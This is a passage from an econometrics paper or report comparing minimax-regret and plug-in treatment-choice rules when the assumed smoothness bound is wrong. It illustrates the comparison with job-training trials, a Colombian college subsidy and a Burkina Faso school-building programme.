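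### The job-training trials

The 14 job-training trials are a less controlled test because they differ in precision and in several characteristics at once. Ishihara and Kitagawa applied the rules to women aged 25 and over in three countries, using the effect on the employment rate as the outcome and setting C = 0.025. If that bound is correct, the plug-in rule's worst-case regret is 11 per cent above the minimum for Japan, 22 per cent for the United Kingdom and 18 per cent for Peru. The hierarchical Bayes rule's worst-case regret is between 2.6 and 3.4 times the minimum.

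For Japan, the minimax-regret rule gives more than 0.6 of the weight to the closest trial, which took place in the United States, while the minimax-MSE estimator gives it about 0.3.

| Target | Estimate with minimax-regret weights | Estimate with minimax-MSE weights |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| United Kingdom | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| Peru | 0.018 | 0.031 |

Suppose the programme costs $1,500 per person and a year's salary is about $30,000. The programme then pays for itself if it raises the employment rate by more than 0.05. The minimax-regret rule recommends it for Japan, but the plug-in rule does not. The rules agree for the other two countries.

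We cannot tell which recommendation for Japan is right, because nobody knows the true effect there, but the difference in expected welfare is small. The United States trial has a standard error of 0.046, and its maximum bias as a guide to Japan is 0.45 times that. Acting on this trial alone would have a worst-case regret of about 0.013, so the minimax-regret rule's worst-case regret cannot be higher. The plug-in rule's extra worst-case regret is therefore at most 11 per cent of 0.013, or about 0.14 percentage points of employment. At a salary of $30,000, that is less than $50 per woman.

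### The two-study example

With only two studies, the percentage loss can be larger. The table below gives worst-case regret for both rules when C is correct, in units of study 1's standard error.

| C | Weight on study 2, minimax-regret | Weight on study 2, plug-in | Worst-case regret, minimax-regret | Worst-case regret, plug-in | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.124 | 0.128 | 4% |
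| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.170 | 0.239 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.170 | 0.248 | 46% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.170 | 0.244 | 44% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 24% |

The increase is largest at intermediate values of C, because the two rules choose nearly the same weights when C is close to zero or very large. The same pattern appears in the straight-line simulation and in Yata's study of school building in Burkina Faso, where the ratio of the two rules' worst-case regrets peaks at an intermediate bound.

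When C exceeds about 0.44, the plug-in rule has higher worst-case regret than a rule that discards study 2. At C = 1, including study 2 reduces the root mean squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises worst-case regret from 0.170 to 0.239.

At C = 1, the plug-in rule's regret is largest when the policy's effect is 0.61 in the target population and −0.39 in study 2's population. The policy maker then rejects a beneficial policy 39 per cent of the time. If the effect is 0.61 in both populations, the plug-in rule's regret is 0.09, compared with 0.17 when using study 1 alone. With an effect of 0.61 in the target population, the plug-in rule does worse than study 1 alone only if the effect in study 2's population is more than 0.55 lower.

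## What changes when the assumed bound is too small or too large

The assumed smoothness bound determines the weights a policy maker puts on the studies, even when the bound is wrong. We can see how much the mistake matters by holding those weights fixed and varying the true bound.

Let β be a rule's maximum bias per unit of C. When no weight is negative, β is the weighted average distance from the studies to the target. With fixed weights the maximum bias is βC, so the formula from Ishihara and Kitagawa becomes

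worst-case regret = s × η(Cβ/s),

where C is now the true bound. The assumed bound matters only because it determined the weights, and therefore β and s.

### Why the two curves cross once

Each rule has a curve of worst-case regret against the true bound, C. At C = 0 there is no bias, and the height of each curve is 0.17 times that rule's s. The plug-in rule has the less noisy estimate, so its s is smaller and its curve starts lower.

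The slope of each curve is β × η′(Cβ/s). Ishihara and Kitagawa show that η′(a), the derivative of η, equals the probability of a mistake in the worst state and rises with a. A small increase in the true bound therefore raises worst-case regret by β times that probability per unit of C. The plug-in rule has the larger β and the smaller s, so its ratio of bias to noise, Cβ/s, is higher at every positive C. Both factors in its slope are then at least as large as the minimax-regret rule's, and its curve is always steeper.

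By construction, the minimax-regret rule has the lowest worst-case regret at the assumed bound, so the difference between the curves (plug-in minus minimax-regret) is zero or positive there. The difference is negative when the true bound is zero and rises as the true bound increases, so it equals zero exactly once, at or below the assumed bound. The plug-in rule is better when the true bound is below this crossing point and worse when it is above.

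Like the formula, the argument requires normal estimates with known standard errors and a symmetric and invariant set of states. The maximum bias must also be proportional to C, as it is for both the Lipschitz class and straight lines with slopes between −C and C. The weights must add up to one and must not depend on the data. If an analyst picks the assumed bound after looking at the estimates, the weights vary from sample to sample and the formula no longer applies.

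The remaining condition is that the plug-in rule has at least as much bias per unit of C as the minimax-regret rule, and strictly less noise. Yata's comparison of the two estimators implies this whenever the minimax-regret rule does not randomise and the two rules differ. If the rules are identical, the curves coincide.

Under the Lipschitz class with a single closest study, the result also holds past the threshold for randomising, if the policy maker does so by adding normal noise. The minimax-regret rule then uses only the closest study, so no weighted average can have a smaller β. The added noise makes the rule's s larger than the closest study's standard error. The plug-in estimate can't be noisier than the closest study, because if it were, switching to that study alone would reduce both noise and bias.

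### The two-study example with a wrong bound

In this example, β is the weight on study 2, which is the more precise study and comes from a population one unit away. With an assumed bound of 0.5, the minimax-regret rule gives study 2 a weight of 0.33, and the plug-in rule gives it 0.67.

| True C | Minimax-regret rule built for 0.5 | Plug-in rule built for 0.5 | Benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
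| 0 | 0.117 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.209 | 0.335 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.762 | 0.170 |

The curves cross at a true bound of about 0.35. If the true bound is 0, the two populations have the same effect and noise is the only problem. The minimax-regret rule then has 46 per cent more worst-case regret, because the standard deviation of its estimate is 46 per cent higher.

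If the true bound is 1, the worst state is almost the same for both rules: the policy's effect is 0.63 in the target population and −0.37 in study 2's population. In this state, the plug-in estimate is slightly negative on average, and the policy maker rejects a good policy 53 per cent of the time. The minimax-regret rule gives study 1 more weight, so the average stays positive and the policy maker rejects the policy 33 per cent of the time. A small rise in the true bound above 1 adds about three times as much to the plug-in rule's worst-case regret as to the minimax-regret rule's.

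Whether a large gap between the populations hurts the plug-in rule more depends on the gap's direction. With an effect of 0.63 in the target population, the plug-in rule leads to more mistakes than the minimax-regret rule only if the effect in study 2's population is more than 0.45 lower. If study 2's population benefits more than the target does, the error in study 2 pushes the policy maker towards the right choice, and the plug-in rule does better. The table therefore describes the worst direction, which a policy maker may or may not have reason to expect.

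With an assumed bound of 1, the minimax-regret rule gives study 2 no weight and the plug-in rule gives it a weight of 0.44.

| True C | Minimax-regret rule built for 1 | Plug-in rule built for 1 | Benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.239 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.448 | 0.170 |

The minimax-regret curve is now flat because the rule ignores study 2 and so is neither harmed nor helped by it. If the two populations are alike, the rule's worst-case regret is more than twice the benchmark's, because study 2 is the better study. The curves cross at about 0.57, so the plug-in rule is better when the true bound is half the assumed one, though only by 0.009.

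### A plug-in rule is a minimax-regret rule for a smaller bound

Under the Lipschitz class, and as long as the minimax-regret rule does not randomise, both rules give study k a weight proportional to

(h − dₖ) / σₖ², or zero if this is negative.

Let h be the distance at which the weight reaches zero. Both rules give the same weights if they have the same h, but at any given assumed bound the plug-in rule has the larger h. The minimax-regret rule's h grows continuously and without limit as its assumed bound falls towards zero, so some smaller bound gives it exactly the weights that the plug-in rule has at the original bound.

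In the two-study example, the matching bounds are as follows.

| Bound used to build the plug-in rule | Bound that gives the minimax-regret rule the same weights |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.61 |

A plug-in rule built for a bound of 0.5 is therefore the benchmark rule if the true bound is 0.20. The curves cross between these two values because the plug-in rule does at least as well as the minimax-regret rule when the true bound is 0.20, but no better when it is 0.5.

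The disagreement about which rule copes better with a wrong bound is therefore partly about how large a bound to build for. A policy maker who likes the plug-in rule's results when populations are similar can get the same results from a minimax-regret rule by assuming a bound of 0.20. A plug-in rule, however, can match only some minimax-regret rules. A plug-in rule built for 1.33 has the same weights as a minimax-regret rule built for 0.5, but no plug-in rule gives study 2 a weight of exactly zero. However large the plug-in rule's assumed bound, the matching minimax-regret bound in the right-hand column stays below 0.752.

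### An overstated bound that leads to randomising

Now suppose study 2, with its standard error of 0.5, is the only evidence. The two rules are identical up to an assumed bound of 0.63, the threshold for randomising, so a mistake within that range changes nothing.

If the assumed bound is 1, the minimax-regret rules randomise, unlike the plug-in rule. The table gives worst-case regret for the plug-in rule and two of the minimax-regret rules: the one that adds normal noise and the one that randomises least.

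| True C | Plug-in (sign of the estimate) | Normal noise | Least-randomising | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.265 | 1.107 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

The plug-in and normal-noise curves cross at a true bound of about 0.79. In principle, a wrong bound could do more harm under some minimax-regret rules than under others, but the difference between these two is small.

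Overstating the bound can raise the normal-noise rule's worst-case regret without limit here. The rule's total noise grows in proportion to the assumed bound, so if the populations are in fact alike, its worst-case regret is 0.136 times that bound. With an assumed bound of 10, it would be 1.36, or 16 times the plug-in rule's 0.085. A plug-in rule built for the same bound would still act on the sign of the estimate, so its regret would not rise.

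*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) uses data from Colombia, where students qualified for a college subsidy by meeting ability and wealth criteria. The policy would raise the ability threshold by 32 points, which would take the subsidy away from some students. The data identify the subsidy's effect only for students at the edge of eligibility, so conclusions about the effect on students further above the threshold depend on C. The estimated gain from raising the threshold is −$6,357 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,115.

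| Assumed C | Largest possible gap between estimated and target effect | Probability of raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $3,604 | 0 |
| 0.010 | $7,207 | 0.06 |
| 0.015 | $10,811 | 0.21 |

A rule based on the sign of this estimate keeps the threshold where it is at all three bounds. If the policy maker assumes 0.015 but the true bound is 0.005, raising the threshold loses between $2,753 and $9,960 per affected student, leaving sampling noise aside. A rule that raises it with probability 0.21 therefore has an expected loss of roughly $570 to $2,050 per student. Qiu and Stoye call their choice of bounds ad hoc, and even the smallest is above their rough guess from effects along the eligibility boundary, so there is a realistic risk that the assumed bound is too large in this case.

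### Are the two errors equally costly?

If the assumed bound is too large, the plug-in rule's advantage is greatest when the true bound is zero, where it equals 0.17 times the difference between the two standard deviations. This is 0.037 in the two-study example with an assumed bound of 0.5. If the assumed bound is too small, the minimax-regret rule's advantage keeps growing with the true bound. It is 0.125 at a true bound of 1 and 0.425 at 2.

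The choice between the rules also depends on how likely each error is. Suppose a policy maker has assumed a bound of 0.5 and thinks the true bound is either 0 or 1. If the aim is a low worst-case regret on average over the two cases, the plug-in rule is better only when the probability of 0 is above 77 per cent. That is a demanding condition, but an analyst who deliberately chose a cautious bound may well believe that the true one is much lower.

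The plug-in rule does better than the minimax-regret rule once the true bound is far enough below the assumed one, and how far depends on the studies. The formula gives the following crossing points for the examples above and for Ishihara and Kitagawa's two simulation designs with 30 studies.

| Setting | Assumed bound | True bound at which the curves cross |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies | 0.5 | 0.35 |
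| Two studies | 1 | 0.57 |
| One study outside the target population | 1 | 0.79 |
| Thirty studies, effects on a straight line | 1 | 0.33 |
| Thirty studies, Lipschitz class | 1 | about 0.6 |

In the straight-line design, the minimax-regret rule is essentially unbiased least squares, and its worst-case regret is 0.052 whatever the true bound. The plug-in rule's worst-case regret is 0.043 when the true bound is 0 and 0.113 when it is 2, so the rule gains little when the slope is flat and loses a lot when it is steep. The plug-in rule compares better in the Lipschitz design, where its worst-case regret is 0.038 against the minimax-regret rule's 0.051 at a true bound of 0, and 0.157 against 0.100 at 2.

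The next table shows what happens in the two-study example as the assumed bound varies and the true bound stays at 0.5.

| Assumed C | Minimax-regret rule | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.161 |

Assuming half the true bound raises the minimax-regret rule's worst-case regret by 10 per cent, and assuming double raises it by 7 per cent, so the two errors are about equally harmful. The plug-in rule does better with an overstated bound than with the correct one, because a larger bound partly corrects the rule's excessive weight on distant data. Someone who has to use a plug-in rule, perhaps because a ministry also wants the estimate, therefore has a reason to enter a bound larger than the one they believe is correct.

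For large errors, which direction is worse depends on whether there is a study from the target population. If there is, overstating the bound can at most make the minimax-regret rule ignore all other evidence, which in the two-study example multiplies worst-case regret by at most 2.24. Understating the bound can increase worst-case regret without limit, because any rule that puts some weight on study 2 can be arbitrarily wrong if the true bound is large enough, while the benchmark stays at 0.170.

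When no study comes from the target population and the true bound C is large, even the best rule has a worst-case regret of C times half the distance to the closest study. As C grows, the ratio of the worst-case regret of a rule built on an understated bound to this minimum approaches 2β divided by the distance to the closest study. If the studies are on average three times as far away as the closest one, the ratio approaches six. Without a target-population study, overstating the bound can be as bad as understating it, or worse, for the minimax-regret rule, because that rule randomises.

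With the 14 job-training trials, the minimax-regret rule can quickly discard evidence as the bound C grows. Ishihara and Kitagawa report that at bounds of 0.040 to 0.045, which another method of choosing C suggests, the closest trial gets nearly all the weight for Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru. For Japan, the closest trial's weight was only a little over 0.6 at C = 0.025. The minimax-MSE estimator still gives substantial weight to other trials at the larger bounds.

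If training had the same effect on employment everywhere, relying on the closest trial alone would have a worst-case regret of 0.78 percentage points of employment for Japan. Pooling all 14 trials would reduce the standard error from 0.046 to 0.007 and worst-case regret to 0.12 points. Assuming identical effects in Japan and eight other countries is extreme, but the example shows how much precision can be lost by using only one trial.

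### What "robust" means in each direction

Yata's school-building study includes a check of this kind. Yata calls the minimax-regret rule more robust to misspecification "toward zero", meaning an assumed bound below the true one. The single crossing supports that description for collections of studies, but it equally supports calling the plug-in rule more robust when the assumed bound is far enough above the true one.

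Some people use "robust" to mean that the calculated limit on regret still holds. Overstating the bound is always safe in this sense. Qiu and Stoye rely on this when they replace the full Lipschitz condition with a weaker one, which allows more states but is easier to handle. If the bound is understated, regret can exceed the limit under both rules. With an assumed bound of 0.5 and a true bound of 1, worst-case regret is 32 per cent above the calculated limit for the minimax-regret rule and 84 per cent above it for the plug-in rule.

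Ignoring study 2 always guarantees regret of at most 0.170, but that limit is needlessly high when 0.076 is achievable. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) use a measure for estimators that penalises assuming either too small or too large a bound. Their "adaptation regret" compares an estimator's performance under each possible bound with the best achievable if that bound were known, then takes the least favourable case. The same idea works for decision rules, with worst-case regret as the measure of performance. The table shows the largest ratio of each rule's worst-case regret to the benchmark's, for two ranges of the true bound in the two-study example.

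| Rule | True C between 0 and 1 | True C between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret, built for 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Plug-in, built for 0.5 | 1.97 | 4.49 |
| Minimax-regret, built for 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Plug-in, built for 1 | 1.40 | 2.63 |

If the true bound is at most 1, the plug-in rule built for a bound of 1 has the smallest maximum ratio of the four rules. If the true bound could be as high as 2, the minimax-regret rule built for 0.5 has the smallest, so neither criterion is best in both cases. Both best rules give study 2 a moderate weight (0.44 or 0.33).

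Extending the range further eventually rules out any fixed nonzero weight on study 2. According to *Adapting to Misspecification*, early work by Bickel in 1984 considered only two bounds, zero and infinity. With those bounds, every rule in the table that puts some weight on study 2 has an infinite ratio, while the rule that uses study 1 alone has a ratio of 2.24.

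## A test on school building in Burkina Faso

Yata applies both kinds of rule to data from a school-building programme in Burkina Faso to decide whether to extend it to more villages. The smoothness bound C limits how fast school enrolment can change with the score that officials used to choose villages. Yata finds the decision each rule leads to, then compares the rules' worst-case regret when C is right and when it is wrong.

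### The villages and the choice

The programme, called BRIGHT (Burkinabé Response to Improve Girls' Chances to Succeed), built primary schools in 132 villages from 2005 to 2008. The Ministry of Education chose them from 293 nominated villages, all with low enrolment. It surveyed each village and gave it a score. The score depended heavily on how many children a school there would serve, including children from neighbouring villages, and the ministry gave extra weight to girls. It then ranked the villages within each department, a local administrative area, and chose the top half.

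The passing score differed between departments, so Yata follows an earlier evaluation by Kazianga, Levy, Linden and Sloan and subtracts each department's cutoff from its villages' scores. Villages with a relative score above zero qualified. The hypothetical new policy lowers the cutoff from 0 to −0.256 to build schools in the top 20 per cent of the 151 ineligible villages in the data, or about 30 new schools.

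The data come from a 2008 survey of about 30 households in each of 287 villages, covering 23,282 children aged 5 to 12. In eligible villages, 49 per cent of children were enrolled in school, compared with 26 per cent in ineligible villages. Yata uses each village's enrolment rate as the outcome and the rate's standard error as the known standard deviation.

In 21 villages, none of the surveyed children were enrolled. The standard error for these villages is zero, which would make the rate look exact, so Yata leaves them out. If, for example, 3 of the 30 target villages had zero enrolment, dropping them would raise the average enrolment without a school from about 23 to 26 per cent, and the estimated gain from building would be too low by the same amount.

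A school costs $4,758 per village, and a village has 416 children. As a standard for value for money, Yata uses a school-building programme in Indonesia that cost $83.77 per additional enrolled child. A BRIGHT school meets this standard if it raises the enrolment rate by at least

4,758 / (416 × 83.77) = 0.137.

The welfare difference is therefore the average gain in enrolment across the target villages, minus 0.137. Yata also reports results that ignore the cost.

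### Extrapolating below the cutoff

Kazianga and colleagues evaluated the schools with a regression discontinuity design, which compares villages that scored just above a cutoff with villages that scored just below it. These villages have almost the same score, but only those above the cutoff qualified for a school, so the difference in enrolment estimates the effect of a school at the cutoff.

The new policy concerns villages with lower scores. For a village with a score of −0.2, the survey records enrolment without a BRIGHT school but not with one. The closest evidence comes from villages that have schools and score just above zero. Suppose enrolment with a school is 0.45 at a score of zero, and C is 0.5. Enrolment with a school at −0.2 could then be between 0.35 and 0.55. If enrolment there without a school is 0.30, the gain is between 0.05 and 0.25, and surveying more children would not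 narrow this range. So a school there may or may not be worth its cost.

Across the target villages, the largest possible error from extrapolating is C times their average distance from the nearest school village. If the target villages' scores are spread evenly between −0.256 and 0, that distance is about 0.13, so a C of 0.5 allows an error of up to 0.065 in either direction.

Yata also assumes that moving the cutoff does not change what enrolment would be in a village with a given score, with or without a school. This may not hold for BRIGHT, because its schools also served neighbouring villages. If some children in a target village already attend a BRIGHT school nearby, some of a new school's pupils may come from that school.

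### Which villages the rules use

For values of C where the minimax-regret rule does not randomise, it compares weighted average enrolment in villages with a school to that in villages without one. At both C = 0.1 and C = 0.5, it uses only villages near the cutoff. It gives weight to all the target villages, but none to villages with scores below −0.256.

When C is 0.1, a few school villages just above the cutoff get positive weight, and villages with smaller standard errors tend to get more. Enrolment then changes so little with the score that a precisely measured village can stand in for its neighbours. When C is 0.5, only the school village closest to the cutoff gets positive weight, and the target villages get almost identical weights. The government should then build if

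enrolment in the closest school village − average enrolment in the target villages ≥ 0.137.

The target villages get equal weights because each counts equally in the welfare criterion. The survey measures each village's enrolment without a school, so the simple average of these measurements has no bias.

The survey covered about 81 children per village, so at C = 0.5 the evidence on a school's effect comes from roughly 81 children in one village. A ministry would be unlikely to decide on 30 schools this way when the survey includes 135 other eligible villages. The criterion still favours this approach because the extrapolation already involves so much bias that a less noisy estimate would do little to prevent mistakes in the worst case.

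The minimax-MSE estimator also uses the target villages and school villages just above the cutoff. Polynomial regressions give weight to villages much further away on both sides.

### What each rule recommends

Yata computes the minimax-regret rule for values of C from 0.05 to 1, in steps of 0.05. Below 0.6, the rule does not randomise. It leads the government to build if the cost is ignored, and not to build at a cost of 0.137. From 0.6 upwards, the rule randomises, and the probability of building moves towards one half as C grows, with or without the cost. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* implies that other minimax-regret rules exist for these values of C, so the exact probabilities depend on which rule the analyst picks.

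The general condition for randomising, that the largest possible bias exceeds 1.25 standard errors, gives a similar threshold. With an average distance of 0.13 and a standard error of 0.06, roughly right for one village with 81 children, randomising starts at a C of about 0.58. It starts at a smaller C when Yata changes the plan to cover the top 30 per cent of ineligible villages, because the target villages are then further from the cutoff on average, and at a larger C when the plan covers the top 10 per cent.

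Yata compares these decisions with three kinds of plug-in rule. The first uses the minimax-MSE estimator under the Lipschitz class. The second uses the same kind of estimator but adds the assumption that a school has the same effect at every score, so the effect at the cutoff applies to the target villages. The third fits a polynomial in the score, with separate coefficients for villages with and without a school, and extends the school villages' curve below the cutoff.

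| Rule | Bound | Decision at a cost of 0.137 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret | Below 0.6 | Do not build |
| Minimax-regret | 0.6 or more | Randomise |
| Minimax-MSE plug-in, with or without constant effects | Close to zero | Build |
| Minimax-MSE plug-in, with or without constant effects | 0.2 or more | Do not build |
| Polynomial plug-in, degrees 1 to 5 | None | Build |

The minimax-regret rule and both minimax-MSE rules therefore agree for C between 0.2 and 0.55. They disagree more with the polynomial rules, whose estimates are close to 0.235, the simple difference in enrolment between eligible and ineligible villages. If that were the true gain, each additional enrolled child would cost about $49, far better value than the Indonesian programme.

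For any C above 0.149, Yata's estimate of the smallest bound consistent with the data, the minimax-regret rule leads the government not to build if the cost is above 0.10. The rule's estimate of the gain is therefore at most 0.10, and an additional enrolled child costs at least $114. The disagreement comes from how far from the cutoff the analyst looks for evidence, because school villages close to the cutoff show a much smaller advantage than school villages in general.

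The decision not to build could easily be wrong. If the estimate at C = 0.5 were exactly 0.10, it would be 0.037 below the cost, less than one standard error. Even without sampling noise, the gain could then be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.165, a range that includes the cost.

### Worst-case regret with the correct bound

Because the expansion is hypothetical, no outcome can show which decision was better, so Yata calculates each rule's worst-case regret. The calculation uses the villages' scores and standard errors, and enrolment rates affect it only through the standard errors. With the same standard errors, the curves would look the same whether BRIGHT schools had doubled enrolment or achieved nothing. The comparison is more realistic than an invented example in one respect, since real villages have unevenly spaced scores and different standard errors.

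When each rule uses the correct C, the plug-in rule without constant effects has higher worst-case regret than the minimax-regret rule, as the theory requires. The ratio between their worst-case regrets is highest at C = 0.6, where the minimax-regret rule starts to randomise.

The plug-in rule that assumes constant effects does much worse than either of the others, especially when C is large, even though it led to the same decision as the other minimax-MSE rule from C = 0.2 upwards. Assuming constant effects leaves out a real source of uncertainty, because under Yata's bound the effect of a school can change by up to 2C per unit of score. At C = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.13, the average effect in the target villages could differ from the effect at the cutoff by 0.13, which is almost as much as a school costs. The estimator that doesn't assume constant effects avoids about half of this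 error because it uses the target villages' own enrolment and extrapolates only enrolment with a school.

The polynomial rules also have much higher worst-case regret than the minimax-regret rule and the plug-in rule without constant effects. This comparison assumes that the Lipschitz class is the set of possible states. Someone who believed that enrolment follows a low-degree polynomial would consider the polynomial estimate unbiased and would not be persuaded.

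### Worst-case regret when the assumed bound is 0.3

To test the effect of a wrong bound, Yata builds each rule assuming C = 0.3 and calculates its worst-case regret for true bounds from 0.05 to 1. The plug-in rule without constant effects is slightly better than the minimax-regret rule when the true bound is close to zero. The minimax-regret rule is better by a non-negligible amount at every true bound above 0.3. In the November 2021 version of the paper, Yata says this advantage starts at 0.2. Both thresholds fit the earlier result that the two rules' regret curves cross once, at or below the assumed bound.

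Yata presents these results as curves. A simplified example shows their rough size. Suppose that 30 target villages are evenly spaced between the two cutoffs, that school villages have the same spacing above zero, and that every village has a standard error of 0.06. With an assumed bound of 0.3, the minimax-regret rule uses the three school villages nearest the cutoff, and the plug-in rule uses eight. Worst-case regret, in units of the enrolment rate, is then as follows.

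| True C | Minimax-regret rule built for 0.3 | Plug-in rule built for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The simplified layout does not match all of Yata's results. For example, the ratio between the rules keeps rising after 0.6 when the bounds are correct. But the curves cross at about 0.2, which is consistent with both versions of the paper. The plug-in rule gains at most 0.002 when the true bound is too small to matter much, and loses 0.023 when the true bound is 1.

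The 2021 version also suggests that an optimistic choice of C "may not be a major concern" for the minimax-regret rule. In the simplified layout this is true for moderate errors. If the true bound is 0.6, twice the assumed one, the rule's worst-case regret is 9 per cent above the lowest possible, and if it is 1, 24 per cent. The policy maker would still badly underestimate the risk, because the true worst case is four times the calculated limit of 0.021. Most of that difference arises because a looser bound makes the decision harder for any rule.

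Yata tries only one assumed bound, 0.3, and compares the rules at 14 true bounds above it but only 5 below, so the test covers understated bounds more fully than overstated ones. A policy maker who built the rules for 0.5 as a precaution would have more reason to worry about an overstated bound. There would still be a single crossing, so the direction of Yata's result does not depend on the choice of 0.3 or on the Burkina Faso data, although the crossing point and the size of the gap do.

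### Differences between villages with the same score

The usual formula for a village's standard error assumes that children's enrolment is independent, but the survey sampled households, and siblings' enrolment is probably correlated. If so, the sampling noise is larger than the formula implies.

A bigger problem is that the standard error covers only the noise from surveying some of a village's children. Villages with the same relative score can also differ in things the score leaves out, such as wealth or distance to a road, and they may come from different departments with different cutoffs. If C is 0.5, two school villages whose scores differ by 0.01 can differ in expected enrolment by at most 0.005, but real villages surely differ by more.

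One remedy is to count these differences as additional noise. If they have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of a single village's enrolment rate rises from 0.06 to about 0.12. In the simplified layout, the minimax-regret rule then no longer randomises at any C up to 1, and at C = 0.5 it uses three or four school villages instead of relying almost entirely on one. Yata's finding that randomising starts at 0.6 therefore depends heavily on how the analyst measures noise.

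Yata has a large-sample result for cases where the variance is unknown and the errors are not normal. An analyst can estimate the variance and use the same formulas if the weighted sum of the errors is close to normal. With many villages, it usually is, as long as no single village has too much weight. At C = 0.5, however, one school village has all the positive weight, so adding more villages would not improve the normal approximation. Its accuracy depends on the number of children surveyed in that village, and it does not account for anything else that makes the village unusual.

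## How to choose a bound the data cannot reveal

Data can show that an assumed smoothness bound is too small, but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may change faster in places where nobody has measured them.

### What the data can rule out

In Burkina Faso, the decision depends on enrolment with a school below the cutoff, where no village has one.

Suppose enrolment with a school is the same at every score above the cutoff. It could stay at that level below the cutoff, or it could fall by 0.2 between scores of 0 and −0.2, perhaps because children there live too far from any school site. The fall would require a C of at least 1, but the survey data would look the same in both cases.

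The data do give a lower limit on C. If enrolment is a differentiable function of the score, C must be at least as large as its steepest slope. Yata estimated the slope at 50 scores on each side of the cutoff, using villages with schools above it and villages without schools below it. Each estimate came from a local quadratic regression, which fits a curve to villages with similar scores. The steepest estimated slope was 0.149 in absolute value.

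This estimate is uncertain. The largest of 100 noisy slopes tends to exceed the largest true slope, and Yata points to a statistical method that could correct for this. But a regression that smooths over neighbouring villages can miss a steep change over a short distance. Expert knowledge is little help, because the score combines several village characteristics and nobody has much intuition about how fast enrolment should change with it. Yata therefore recommends computing the decision for a range of plausible bounds, including the estimated lower limit.

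With several trials, any two results give a lower limit on C, which is the difference between their effects divided by the distance between their populations. The 14 job-training results come from eight papers. Some of these papers report men and women separately, which gives five comparisons between men and women in the same country and age group. Ishihara and Kitagawa count the difference between men and women as one unit of distance, so the gap in effects in each comparison is itself a lower limit on C.

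The estimated gaps in the effect on the employment rate are 0.240 in Argentina, 0.086 in Colombia and between 0.031 and 0.046 in the other three comparisons. Part of these gaps is sampling noise. A chi-squared test that all five gaps are zero gives a statistic of 18.6, above the 5 per cent critical value of 11.1, so the test rejects a C of zero. For a C of 0.025 the statistic is 10.7, just below the critical value, so the test does not reject it.

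### Letting the estimates pick the bound

When prior information about C is available, Ishihara and Kitagawa would use it to set C. When it isn't, they try two methods that choose C from the data, and they say neither has a theoretical justification.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst removes one result, treats its population as the target, and uses the other 13 results to decide whether to adopt the programme there. The score is the removed trial's estimated effect if the decision is to adopt, and zero otherwise. The analyst repeats this for all 14 results and adds up the scores. Ishihara and Kitagawa did this for nine bounds from 0.005 to 0.045 and chose 0.025, the smallest bound with the highest total.

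At that bound, the decision matched the sign of the removed estimate in 11 of 14 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 11 of the 14 estimates are positive, so adopting the programme everywhere without any data would have matched just as many.

The exercise is also easier than the real decision, because ten of the 14 results have another result from the same paper one unit away, whereas no trial took place in Japan, the United Kingdom or Peru. Removing a whole paper at a time would be a more realistic test.

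The other method is marginal likelihood maximisation, a form of empirical Bayes, in which the analyst estimates part of a prior from the data. Ishihara and Kitagawa assume that the target effect is normally distributed around zero, and they treat every combination of gaps between the target and the study populations that C allows as equally likely. They calculate how likely the observed estimates are under each C from 0.005 to 0.100, then pick the C that makes them most likely. This gave 0.040 for Japan and Peru and 0.045 for the United Kingdom.

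Marginal likelihood can count against a large bound, but only because of the prior. Suppose the data show that two populations differ by exactly 0.3. Any bound C of at least 0.3 allows this. But under a prior in which all gaps up to C are equally likely, a gap close to 0.3 is half as likely when C is 0.6 as when C is 0.3. Maximizing marginal likelihood therefore gives a C of 0.3, the smallest bound that fits the data.

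With noisy data, the method can pick an even smaller C. In the two-study example, study 1 (from the target population) has a standard error of 1 and study 2 has a standard error of 0.5, so the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 1.12. With a uniform prior on the gap between the populations and no prior information about the target effect, the method picks a C of zero whenever the two estimates differ by less than 1.12. If the true gap is 1, this happens in 51 per cent of samples. The policy maker then assumes that study 2 has no bias and gives it a weight of 0.8.

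Ishihara and Kitagawa also apply their rule to the COVID-19 drug remdesivir, using six results from four trials. They considered six results too few for cross-validation, so they based a C of 0.01 on a weighted regression. C has to cover the steepest slope, but a regression line gives an average one, so this value is also closer to a lower limit.

The paper's introduction also mentions building the set of allowed states from confidence sets for the study effects, but the paper does not develop this option. It could work if the effects follow a straight line, because the target would lie on the same line and limits on the study effects would limit its slope. Under the Lipschitz class, a confidence set would limit the study effects but not the gap between them and the target, so the policy maker would still need C.

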